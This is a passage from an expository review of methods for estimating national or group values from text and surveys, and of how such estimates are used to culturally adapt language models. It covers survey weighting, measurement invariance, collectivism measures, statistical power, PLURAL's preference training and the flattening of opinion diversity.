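| All four (raking, a standard method) | 0.541 |

Standard weights mostly made the predictions worse. One reason is that the inferred ages were too low, with a typical median of 22 when the polls implied 29, so the weights corrected for more bias than there was. Another is that some cells contained very few people, who received very large weights.

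Giorgi and colleagues fixed much of this by adjusting the inferred characteristics to match national figures for Twitter users and by merging small cells. With at least 50 people per cell, weighting by income raised the correlation to 0.674. They chose such settings by testing accuracy on the same four outcomes, so the gain might be smaller for other outcomes. Three of the four concern health and the other is life satisfaction, so the study doesn't show that weighting improves estimates of values.

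Weighting also assumes that the writers in a cell resemble the other people in it. In the example with the two age groups, suppose support is 30% among old people who write but 20% among all old people. The true figure for the population is then 40%, but the weighted estimate is still 46%. Neither more text from the same writers nor a more accurate census would reduce this error.

Weighting the texts cannot restore a post that a censor deleted or an opinion that nobody thought worth writing down. It also requires knowing something about the author, which is rarely possible for an anonymous web page and makes little sense for a page that a machine wrote. For most of the web, even the author's country is unknown.

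## What would a sound test against surveys look like?

When a text estimate disagrees with a survey, the survey may be wrong. National surveys have a clear advantage over web text because researchers know whom they asked and what they asked. But respondents in two countries may understand a question or use the answer scale differently, so their answers can differ for reasons unrelated to their values.

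### One question, several meanings

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group. Researchers check it by looking at how the answers to related questions go together. In the usual model, an answer depends on an underlying attitude, such as support for equal roles for men and women:

answer = τ + λ · attitude + error

The loading λ shows how strongly the question reflects the attitude, and the intercept τ is the typical answer of someone whose attitude is at zero. Comparing country averages requires both λ and τ to be the same across countries. Suppose the average attitude is zero in two countries, but τ is 3.0 in one and 3.4 in the other. Their average answers will differ by 0.4 although their average attitudes are the same.

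Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016), in *Clusters of cultures*, fitted such models to the answers that 64,602 people in 47 countries gave to 15 statements about family and gender roles in the 2008 European Values Study. They first grouped countries where the answers were related in similar ways. The table shows the loadings of four statements in 16 western countries and in a group of 21 mostly formerly communist ones. A positive loading means that people who agree with the statement tend to favour equal roles. The corrected figures adjust for some people's habit of agreeing with everything.

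| Statement | West | West, corrected | Formerly communist | Formerly communist, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men should take equal responsibility for home and children | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| A job is the best way for a woman to be independent | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Young children suffer if their mother works | −0.64 | −0.72 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| Most women really want a home and children | −0.49 | −0.57 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

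In the West, people who agreed that most women really want a home and children tended to reject equal roles. In the other group, this relation appears reversed in the uncorrected answers and nearly absent in the corrected ones. A researcher who takes agreement with this statement as a sign of traditional views will therefore measure something different in Russia than in Sweden.

The differences may be smaller than the table suggests. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues grouped the countries in a way that brings out contrasts, and their model fitted the answers imperfectly everywhere. It fitted best in north-western Europe, perhaps because the statements were first written for Western Europeans. Some of the odd results disappeared when the researchers kept only the 12 most similar countries in the formerly communist group.

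The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart argue that invariance isn't necessary. They think country averages are meaningful if they predict outside facts, such as how democratic a country is, even when individuals' answers to the different questions don't correlate. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues accept this for an index that combines distinct things, such as an index of social status based on education, income and occupation, but reject it for questions that are supposed to measure the same thing.

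The dispute matters most to a test of text estimates when the method estimates a broad attitude or value. If it scores a country's newspapers on egalitarianism, a mismatch with the survey may only mean that the survey question doesn't measure egalitarianism there. By contrast, a method that predicts how many people will agree with one statement can be right whatever the statement means to them.

### Agreeing with everything and wanting to look good

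Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing "acquiescence". Van Vlimmeren and colleagues cite research that found it more often among older and less educated people, and more in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. If the people of one country add 0.3 points to every answer out of habit, they will seem 0.3 points more traditional on statements that all express traditional views. Wording half the statements the other way cancels the error in the average. In the 47-country study, correcting for acquiescence changed the order of countries mainly within the formerly communist group.

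Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements whatever they say, doesn't affect newspapers and forum posts, because their writers weren't answering survey questions. An accurate text estimate would therefore disagree with the survey wherever acquiescence had created a difference between countries.

Respondents may also give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias). This seems to be a minor problem for values. *On being better than average in values* (Elster, Bardi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found little sign of it when people reported how important various values are to them. Questions about conduct that is illegal or shameful in some countries may be more affected.

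### Objections to Hofstede's scores

Hofstede defended the use of IBM employees by arguing that they worked for the same company and had similar educations, so any remaining differences between countries had to be cultural. But matching people on education could hide part of the difference between whole populations, because the better educated may be less typical of some countries than of others. Hedrih (2026), in *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research*, describes a study of 95 countries in which more educated people were culturally closer to Western nations. Samples made up largely of students, as in the 90-society comparison of everyday norms, could hide differences in the same way.

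*Individualism–collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2026) compares Hofstede's individualism scores with later measures and finds that the scores greatly overstate how individualist English-speaking countries are and how collectivist East Asian ones are. So when language models answer as people of a named nationality and match these scores, they may partly be matching an outdated stereotype.

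Akaliyski and colleagues offer a new index for 102 countries and territories, based on nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. It's probably a better measure to test against, but comparing a text score with both this index and the World Values Survey doesn't provide two independent tests, because the index draws on that survey's data.

### What is collectivism?

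Collectivism roughly means putting relationships and group obligations before personal wishes. In *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 76 studies found the usual questionnaires no better than chance at showing East Asians to be more collectivist than Westerners, as scholars of East Asia had expected them to be.

Some researchers blamed answering styles. Others pointed to the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against those around them. An American who helps relatives more than other Americans do may report being very devoted to family, while a Japanese person who helps just as much may not. Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, accept that there is evidence for both explanations, but argue that the main mistake was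 to confuse two concepts, general warmth towards people and duties in close relationships.

The press release for their study, ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, gives agreeing that "pleasure is spending time with others" as an example of warmth, and believing that families should care for ageing parents at home as an example of duty. Duty doesn't require warmth or even trust. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* describes research in which people in Ghana were much more likely than Americans to believe their friends were secretly plotting against them.

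Talhelm and colleagues gave a new questionnaire about duties to 12,247 people in 100 countries. Scores were highest in Africa and South Asia, lower in East, Southeast and Central Asia, and lowest in North America, Europe and Australia. The new questionnaire was also better than older ones at predicting behaviour, including how many people live alone and whether people give blood to relatives or to strangers.

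The distinction between warmth and duty seems sound, but the evidence has two weaknesses. If researchers prefer a questionnaire partly because it shows the expected difference between East and West, its results can't also confirm that expectation. Giving blood to a relative is itself a duty in a close relationship, so a questionnaire about such duties has an advantage in predicting it.

Other researchers define collectivism in ways that conflict with this one. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* uses an index based on the qualities that people consider important in children. Choosing religious faith or obedience raises a person's collectivism score, and choosing a feeling of responsibility lowers it. The two measures probably concern different kinds of responsibility, one towards family and one for oneself. But a value axis would give the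 word "responsibility" a single score, so a high score would count as collectivist by one measure and individualist by the other.

### What people value and what they think others value

However good the questionnaire, researchers must choose whether to ask respondents about their own values or those of the people around them. Elster and colleagues asked 993 adults in online panels in the United States, China and Malaysia about both, on a scale from 1 to 6. The Americans' average rating for power was 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for most other people, while the Chinese averages were 3.45 and 4.03. The Chinese participants valued power more than the Americans did by their own account, but the two groups ascribed almost the same level of it to others.

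In the published averages for all ten Schwartz values, the differences between the United States and China in people's own values correlate at only 0.39 with the differences in the values they attribute to others. The correlation is 0.49 for the United States and Malaysia, and 0.81 for China and Malaysia. Correlations over ten values are imprecise, but these suggest that a text method could capture perceived values perfectly and still do badly when tested against people's own values.

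For their Re3Culture dataset, described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their own values and those of their community. They also had language models answer as members of each culture. In nearly every case, the models' answers were closer to the values people ascribed to their community than to people's own values. Some prompts asked for widely shared values, which makes this result more likely, but others asked for one person's own judgement.

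Since language models learn from text, this suggests that text may record perceived norms better than private values. The evidence is indirect because developers had trained these models further after pretraining. A direct test would score a group's own corpus and compare the result with both sets of answers. A researcher needs to say beforehand which set the estimate is meant to match. Otherwise, an estimate that fails to match one set could be reported as a success because it matches the other.

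Re3Culture also shows how much people within a culture differ. Yao and colleagues compared average scores on the ten Schwartz values. Demographic groups within a culture, such as age groups, were 0.306 points apart on a six-point scale, and whole cultures were 0.354 apart. All four cultures are Asian, so a comparison with Sweden or Nigeria might give a larger gap. Small groups also differ more by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, two random groups of 30 people from the same population will be about 0.16 points apart on average. Even so, a corpus written mostly by young people might misrepresent a country nearly as badly as a corpus from a neighbouring country would.

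In one study, participants ranked the values that mattered to them in realistic situations, such as whether a person should avoid the spotlight. Their questionnaire answers put pairs of values in the same order only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but far below it in questions about personal life choices. A language model sorted the ranked values into Schwartz's ten categories, which may have added errors. But people mostly write about particular situations, so a text score could be accurate and still disagree with an abstract questionnaire.

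### A match without any group's text

A text method can also agree with survey data for reasons unrelated to the group. Survey answers largely follow the circle in Schwartz's theory, with achievement next to power and conformity opposite self-direction. A method could recover this circle from a country's newspapers without measuring what people in that country value.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, recovered much of the pattern of similarities between values without using any group's texts. They used general-purpose language models to turn each of a questionnaire's 57 items, such as one about forming one's views independently, into a vector. Because the items share a style and sentence structure, even opposing items have similar raw vectors, so the researchers corrected for what the items have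 in common. The resulting similarities between 19 values explained 55% of the variation in the similarities found in human answers, a correlation of about 0.74.

Pellert and colleagues propose the method as a cheap aid for developing questionnaires, and it looks useful for that. The models had already learned from a great deal of general text. But if the questionnaire's wording alone gives 0.74, a researcher who gets the same result from a Korean corpus has learned nothing about Koreans from it.

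### How many countries are enough?

For a correlation r over n countries, the usual significance test calculates

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 13 countries, t has to exceed 2.20 to be significant at the 5% level, which means the correlation has to exceed about 0.55, the threshold mentioned earlier. The table shows this threshold for several numbers of countries, and the chance of reaching it if the true correlation is 0.4.

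| Countries | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.55 | 26% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 51% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 83% |
| 90 | 0.21 | 98% |

In a study of 13 countries, only correlations above 0.55 count as significant. Such a study will therefore miss a moderate correlation about three times out of four, and when it does find one, it will overestimate its size.

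Random error in the measures makes detection harder still. Reliability is the share of a score's variation that isn't random error, and the expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of text × reliability of survey)

The collectivism index that counts responsibility as individualist has a reliability of 0.68 across countries, estimated from how strongly the answers to its questions correlate. If the text score has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two would appear as 0.8 × √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.47. With 13 countries, a correlation of that size would usually not be statistically significant.

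The correction requires the reliability of the country scores. Elster and colleagues report reliabilities between 0.63 and 0.94 for individuals, but averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the random error. For text, a researcher can divide each country's corpus into two random halves, score both, and correlate the results across countries. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full corpus has a reliability of 0.75 by the formula given earlier for averaging raters. Dividing the observed correlation between the text and survey scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates the true correlation. This corrects only for random error, not for acquiescence or a question whose meaning changes.

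Countries are also not independent cases. Neighbours often share a religion, a language or a history, and when van Vlimmeren and colleagues grouped countries purely by their patterns of answers, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Sweden ended up together. If n countries fall into regions of m countries each, a rough estimate of the number of independent cases is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂]

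Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how alike two countries in the same region are in their text scores and survey scores, from 0 (no more than any two countries) to 1 (identical). With 48 countries in eight regions of six, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ both at 0.7, the effective number of countries is about 14. A correlation then needs to exceed about 0.53, compared with 0.28 under the standard test.

One remedy is to calculate correlations only within regions. Like Silva's control for region, this also removes real cultural differences, so it makes sense to report the correlation both within regions and across all of them.

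### A design for a better test

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether online forums reveal how acceptable people in 60 countries find divorce, abortion and eight other things. The researcher would first write down the target, such as the average answer that adults in each country give for themselves in a certain year. Someone more interested in norms would instead choose what respondents think most people in their country would say. If several questions are supposed to measure one attitude, the researcher should check their loadings and drop any question whose loading changes sign between regions.

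The researcher would then develop the method on 20 of the countries and test it on the other 40. Countries in the same region should go into the same set, because Denmark's survey answers are a good guide to Norway's. Before looking at any survey results for the 40 test countries, the researcher would fix the corpus, the axis words or the model, the scoring formula and the result that would count as a failure. This prevents the researcher from inflating the method's accuracy by trying dozens of methods and reporting the best. If the method uses a language model, the researcher should ideally publish the estimates before the survey results come out, because the model may otherwise have been trained on those results.

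The main result should be the between-group correlation. The researcher correlates text and survey scores across the 40 test countries for each of the ten questions, then averages the ten correlations. Repeating the calculation on random selections of whole regions gives a confidence interval that accounts for similarities between neighbouring countries. The researcher can also report a within-group correlation as a secondary result.

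The text score then has to compete with cheaper estimates, such as a neighbouring country's answers, national income or the previous wave of the same survey. Suppose the text score correlates at 0.6 with the survey, while income correlates at 0.7 with both. The correlation between text and survey with income held constant is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)] = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

Most of the apparent match then only reflects the difference between rich and poor countries. Income may have shaped people's values, so this doesn't prove the text score wrong, but it means the forums add little to published income figures. Two further baselines, the same model without any country's corpus and the model with the corpora swapped between countries, show whether the group's own text matters.

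Finally, the researcher would compare the level and spread of the estimated country averages with those in the survey, since a correlation ignores both. The Wasserstein distance would then compare the whole distribution of answers within each country. The researcher would also check whether the method reproduces the gap between young and old respondents, because errors for different age groups can cancel out in a national average and reappear when someone applies the method to a younger population.

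## How are group value estimates used to adapt AI systems, and do they help?

A developer who wants a chatbot to suit people in India needs an estimate of what Indians value and a way to adapt the model to it. Recent systems mostly take such estimates from surveys rather than from texts written by the group. Adaptation usually brings a model's answers somewhat closer to survey results, but there is much less evidence that it benefits users.

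### Where the estimate enters the system

Developers use four main methods to adapt AI systems with group value estimates. An adapter, mentioned in the table, is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

| Method | What serves as the estimate | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on local text | Whatever values the texts happen to contain | The model's own parameters |
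| Instructing a model to answer as a member of a culture | What the model already knows about the group, sometimes with survey results added | The prompt |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | A country's typical answers | An adapter that learns to give those answers |
| Training on preferences generated from surveys | Individual respondents' answers, rewritten as advice | An adapter that learns to favour one reply over another |

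Training on local text is the only adaptation method that relies on a group's own writing, and its results have been disappointing. Developers have built regional models such as Nanda for Hindi and Jais for Arabic. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe regional models as often "fluent but foreign", because they write the local language well but still reflect American values. Choenni and colleagues' experiments also suggest that training a model on text in a particular language gives developers little control over the values it expresses.

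Some systems combine methods. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large model play both characters in everyday scenes set in a particular country, such as a senior researcher and a student discussing a project. The instructions to the characters included Hofstede's dimensions and a cultural map based on the World Values Survey, so much of the conversations' cultural content came from surveys. They then trained seven smaller models on the conversations. On 44 World Values Survey questions in five countries, the mismatch between the models' answers and people's answers fell by 15% for one model and by less than 8% for five, and rose slightly for the other.

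### Why developers choose surveys

Agarwal and colleagues chose survey data because researchers have refined survey methods over decades, using national samples, trained interviewers and the same questions everywhere. They also wanted to include countries that other datasets barely cover. PRISM, for example, a well-known collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies, includes nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) also describes the World Values Survey as usefully large and diverse, but warns that the answers are sensitive and need privacy protection when developers train on them.

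Survey respondents are also known to belong to the group, whereas most web text comes from people whose group is unknown. But a developer can use this method only for groups that someone has surveyed.

Surveys often serve as the test as well. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, tests its method on 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's global surveys. If the target and the test come from the same survey, a good score may only mean that the system has learned to predict answers to that survey.

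### Telling a model whom to represent

The easiest method is to tell the model to answer as a member of a country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The models had to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. The score is 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance between the model's percentages and the survey's, so 1 is a perfect match. The table shows results for prompts in English.

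| Instruction | China, average of 8 models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average of 8 models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| The same, with five real survey results | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.898 |

The instruction helped GPT-5 more than it helped the average model. The five real results raised the average for China but not for Germany, perhaps because the models already contained more information about German opinion. In this study, unlike most described earlier, writing the prompt in the country's language usually improved the match further.

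Liu and colleagues also compared each country's answers with the average answers of all 66 countries. This average did about as well as the estimates that scored above 0.8, and it matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did without instructions.

### Personas made from measured values

If an instruction names only the country, the model has to fill in the values and may use a stereotype. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) supplied the values instead in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They took real respondents' answers to the ten survey items behind the same cultural map and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". The wording was meant to keep the model from inferring too much, such as that a person who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything.

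A persona consists of one respondent's sentences. The model answers a new question once for each persona, and averaging its answer probabilities gives the estimate for the country. Abels and colleagues tested this on 35 other questions from the World Values Survey in ten countries, nine of which have unusual combinations of values. In most cases, these personas gave smaller errors than naming the country or describing respondents by age, education and similar traits. The gains were largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana, which considerably narrowed the gap in error between them and countries like Britain.

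The estimated answers still varied less than people's answers. The usual remedy is to raise the "temperature", a setting that evens out the probabilities of the options, but this can also move the average. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is that option's number on the scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. A temperature T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β keeps the average unchanged. Suppose the question is how important religion is, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important).

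| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 1.54 |
| After raising T to 2 | 44% | 44% | 6% | 6% | 1.75 |
| After restoring the average | 55% | 38% | 4% | 3% | 1.54 |

Without the correction, spreading out the answers would by itself make the country seem less religious. The researchers chose T for each question using people's answers to all the other questions. The corrected spread was much closer to the real one.

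The method is a good way to predict answers to new questions in a country that already has a survey, but it can't help where there is none. The test was also fairly easy, because some of the 35 questions are closely related to the ten items. Someone who says that God is very important in their life will probably say the same of religion. The gains might be smaller for less related questions, such as those about data privacy.

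### What survey answers leave out

A survey answer records that family is very important to someone, but not how that person would treat an uncle who asks for money. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on such answers behave differently in a practical task. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, then had every adapter judge which texts from every culture were offensive. The test used 68,607 texts in many languages.

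If training on Korean survey answers teaches a model something specific to Korean culture, the Korean adapter should do best on Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each adapter's score on its own culture's texts by the best score any adapter reached on those texts, then averaged the ten results. For example, if the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korean contributes 0.9. The table shows this distinctiveness score and the accuracy (F1) on offensive texts for three small models. The norms come from NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the behaviour expected in different countries.

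| Training data | Distinctiveness: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | F1: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Survey and norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

When Llama's adapters were trained on survey answers alone, the adapter for a culture often did worse on that culture's texts than adapters for other cultures did. Adding norms made all three models more distinctive, plausibly because descriptions of expected behaviour are closer to the task. Adding Wikipedia articles about each culture helped only Llama, and adding both norms and articles never did better than the survey alone.

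A high distinctiveness score is harder to interpret than a low one. Ten identical adapters would all tie for best and score a perfect 1, so Qwen's 0.94 may only mean that its adapters behave alike.

Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from learning to answer in the required form. Llama gave unusable answers to 21% of the prompts before any training and to 11% after training on the survey. Answer format also affects scores on a test of general knowledge. Training on survey answers lowered Llama's score on this test from 45.4 to 42.8, which Adilazuarda and colleagues describe as interference with factual knowledge. But Gemma scored only 8.1 after training on norms alone, and it is very unlikely to have lost most of its factual knowledge. The researchers suspect that it had become worse at following instructions.

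### How PLURAL turns answers into advice

PLURAL uses survey answers to write the kind of advice a chatbot might give. Agarwal and colleagues started with a joint dataset from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, covering 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 of 59 groups of questions, dropping those about personal habits or facts, such as whether elections are fair. The first release covers 20 countries, with 100 people from each chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education.

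One example is based on the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The survey asks whether people have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or would never do so. A language model used her answers and background to write a realistic request for advice, in which a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month and the worker is afraid of being fired. The model also wrote a preferred reply, which advises against the strike and recommends reporting the danger through official channels, and a dispreferred reply, which favours joining. A second step expanded both replies to the length of a typical chatbot answer.

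The preferred reply implies that the woman would never join such a strike, but the language model supplied the reasons in it. She may think strikes are wrong, or she may fear for her job. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% agreed with the direction of the respondent's answers, but such a check cannot recover reasons that the survey did not collect.

They then trained a separate adapter for each of five countries with direct preference optimisation. For each pair of replies, this method minimises

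loss = −log σ(β × [change in log P(preferred) − change in log P(dispreferred)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), P is the probability that the model gives to a reply, and the changes are relative to the original model. In PLURAL, β is 0.1. At the start both changes are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 3 and lowers that of the dispreferred reply by 7, the loss falls to 0.31.

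### How much of PLURAL's gain is specific to a country?

Agarwal and colleagues tested the models against GLOBE, an older study that used answers from about 17,300 middle managers to score societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. Because GLOBE is separate from the surveys used in training, it is a better test than many others. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, for instance whether to give bonuses equally or by merit. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the average difference between a model's nine scores and the country's.

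Training a small version of Llama on PLURAL reduced its error for all five countries, by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and even including the country's actual GLOBE scores often didn't help. In a further test of two Qwen models on Brazil, training on PLURAL reduced the error by 6% to 7%.

The data contain differences between countries. A simple classifier identified which of the five countries a respondent came from with 89% accuracy using the survey answers, and 78% using the examples generated from them. But most of these differences disappeared in training. The five countries' GLOBE profiles are 0.494 points apart on average, while the five adapted models are 0.089 apart, or 18% as much. Training on the preferred replies, without the dispreferred ones, kept up to 30% of the differences.

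For India, the error fell by 27.7%, from 1.304 to 0.943. If the model trained for Japan is 0.089 points from the model trained for India, its error for India is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032, which is still 21% lower than the original model's error. So most of the improvement for India might have come from training on almost any country's answers. The remaining error is also nearly twice the average distance between two of the countries, though part of it may arise because the rating model uses the scale differently from GLOBE's managers.

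Agarwal and colleagues tested whether real survey answers matter. With 5,000 training examples each, PLURAL reduced the error for India by 18.1%, while examples based on invented Indian personas reduced it by 7.0%. Survey answers therefore help, but comparing two Indian datasets can't show how much of the benefit is specific to India.

### Does a closer match help users?

Matching a survey, behaving suitably in a conversation and satisfying a user are different outcomes, and few studies measure more than one. PLURAL comes closest, because it also asked people to judge replies. In a blind comparison, 104 evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan read replies from the original and adapted models and chose the reply more typical of values commonly held in their country. The table shows how likely they were to choose the adapted model's reply. Another 72 evaluators compared the adapted model with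 one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies.

| Comparison | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the original model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| With the Community Alignment model | 62% | 52% | not tested |

The results are statistically significant for India and Japan but not for Brazil, so people could notice the adaptation in two of the three countries. They would notice it less in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the automatic ratings of the two models differed most. Most of the evaluators were men, and in India and Brazil most were under 30.

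A reply can be typical of a country without being what a user there wants. One Japanese evaluator described Japanese society as valuing harmony but personally cared more about individual expression. Some evaluators may also have judged replies by surface details. For example, an Indian evaluator called a reply "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion.

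Studies of actual use mostly concern style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI-written drafts that were either more indirect or more direct. The Japanese participants kept slightly more of the indirect drafts, which matched their culture's usual style (a score of 0.904, compared with 0.869 for the direct drafts). The Americans kept about the same amount of both (0.945 for the direct drafts and 0.937 for the indirect ones). Both groups kept most of the AI's text, so keeping a draft is weak evidence that participants liked it.

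The review *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026) describes larger effects on trust. A Thai chatbot for older people gained trust by using Buddhist principles and traditional idioms, whereas users quickly abandon chatbots that are merely translated. The review also reports that people trust and use chatbots more when they are designed with the community. These projects asked future users what they wanted, so their success is little evidence of whether adapting a model to a national average helps.

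That average may also suit many people badly. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between replies to 60 everyday requests. Each reply leaned either traditional or secular, and stressed either security or self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people preferred each of the four combinations. A developer who can let users choose may therefore not need an estimate for the whole country.

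### What people want AI to show of their culture

A developer can ask people what an AI system should get right about their culture instead of asking what they value. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries. Respondents picked the three aspects of identity most important to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition came first, at 48%, followed by family at 39% and nationality at 36%. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe, compared with 12% in Italy. Respondents could also name things AI should never depict, and religion and tradition were prominent among these. For such topics, a good response may be to ask the user or decline, which a score on a value dimension would not show. The samples were uneven, though, and all the Nigerian respondents were under 35.

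van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, compared answers from nine of these countries with how three models describe each culture. People had written in their own words which artifacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important. A language model sorted their answers, and the three models' descriptions, into 11 categories such as cuisine, customs and architecture. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match was worse for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend.

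The three models made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers attribute this to a shared bias in training data, but a simpler explanation is that the study counted only whether a category appeared. People name a few things, while a chatbot's long description mentions nearly everything. If every model mentions all 11 categories equally often, each category gets a share of 9%. People's share for architecture in Japan was 56%, so every model would be 47 points too low there. The models' errors would correlate perfectly even if they had learned from entirely different texts.

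The measure of people's own priorities is also less certain than it seems. Religious rituals made up only 3% of the labels for their open answers, although 48% of people in the wider survey chose religion or tradition from a list. These percentages come from different questions and have different bases, but the labelling also affects the result. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and a Buddhist festival, and the answer was labelled as architecture, events, customs and values, but not religion. A developer who relied on these labels might give Japanese users more content about architecture when they had asked for more about religion.

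## What harm can culturally adapted AI do, and what can be said in reply?

The best-documented harm is flattening, the loss of differences of opinion within a group. There is also good evidence that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. Other worries, such as governments deciding what counts as local values, rest on a few cases or on argument alone. Most of these harms have partial remedies, but there is little evidence of how well the remedies work for real users.

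### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

Suppose 60% of people in a country think a grown-up daughter should move home to look after an ill parent, and 40% think she needn't. A chatbot adapted to the country has estimated these shares perfectly, but always gives the more common answer. It then tells every user that the daughter should move home, and never gives the answer that 40% of people hold.

Some ways of scoring cultural match reward a chatbot for always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of a group gives one answer to a question and 40% gives the other, a chatbot that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. One that gives the two answers in the correct proportions will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who picks the chatbot with the higher score will therefore pick the one that never gives the minority's answer.

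Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this pattern in six small open models. They fine-tuned the models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer 31 questions as personas such as a Chinese female teacher. Alignment measures how close each persona's answer is to the real answers, with partial credit for near misses. Diversity measures how much personas from different countries differ from each other, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows diversity, how often the models gave the most common human answer, and how many different options they used per question.

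| Model | Diversity, before and after | Most common human answer, before and after | Options used, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3 | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
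| People | 37.9 | 50% | 3.6 |

Training raised alignment for every model, by up to 11.9 points out of 100. But most of the trained models gave the most common answer more often than people do, and some gave nearly every persona the same answer.

The human diversity score of 37.9 is based on comparing individuals, so it can't separate differences between countries from disagreement within them. Two countries with the same 60/40 split on a question would get a diversity of 48 on it, although they don't differ. Still, a model that uses barely more than one option per question has lost most of both kinds of difference.

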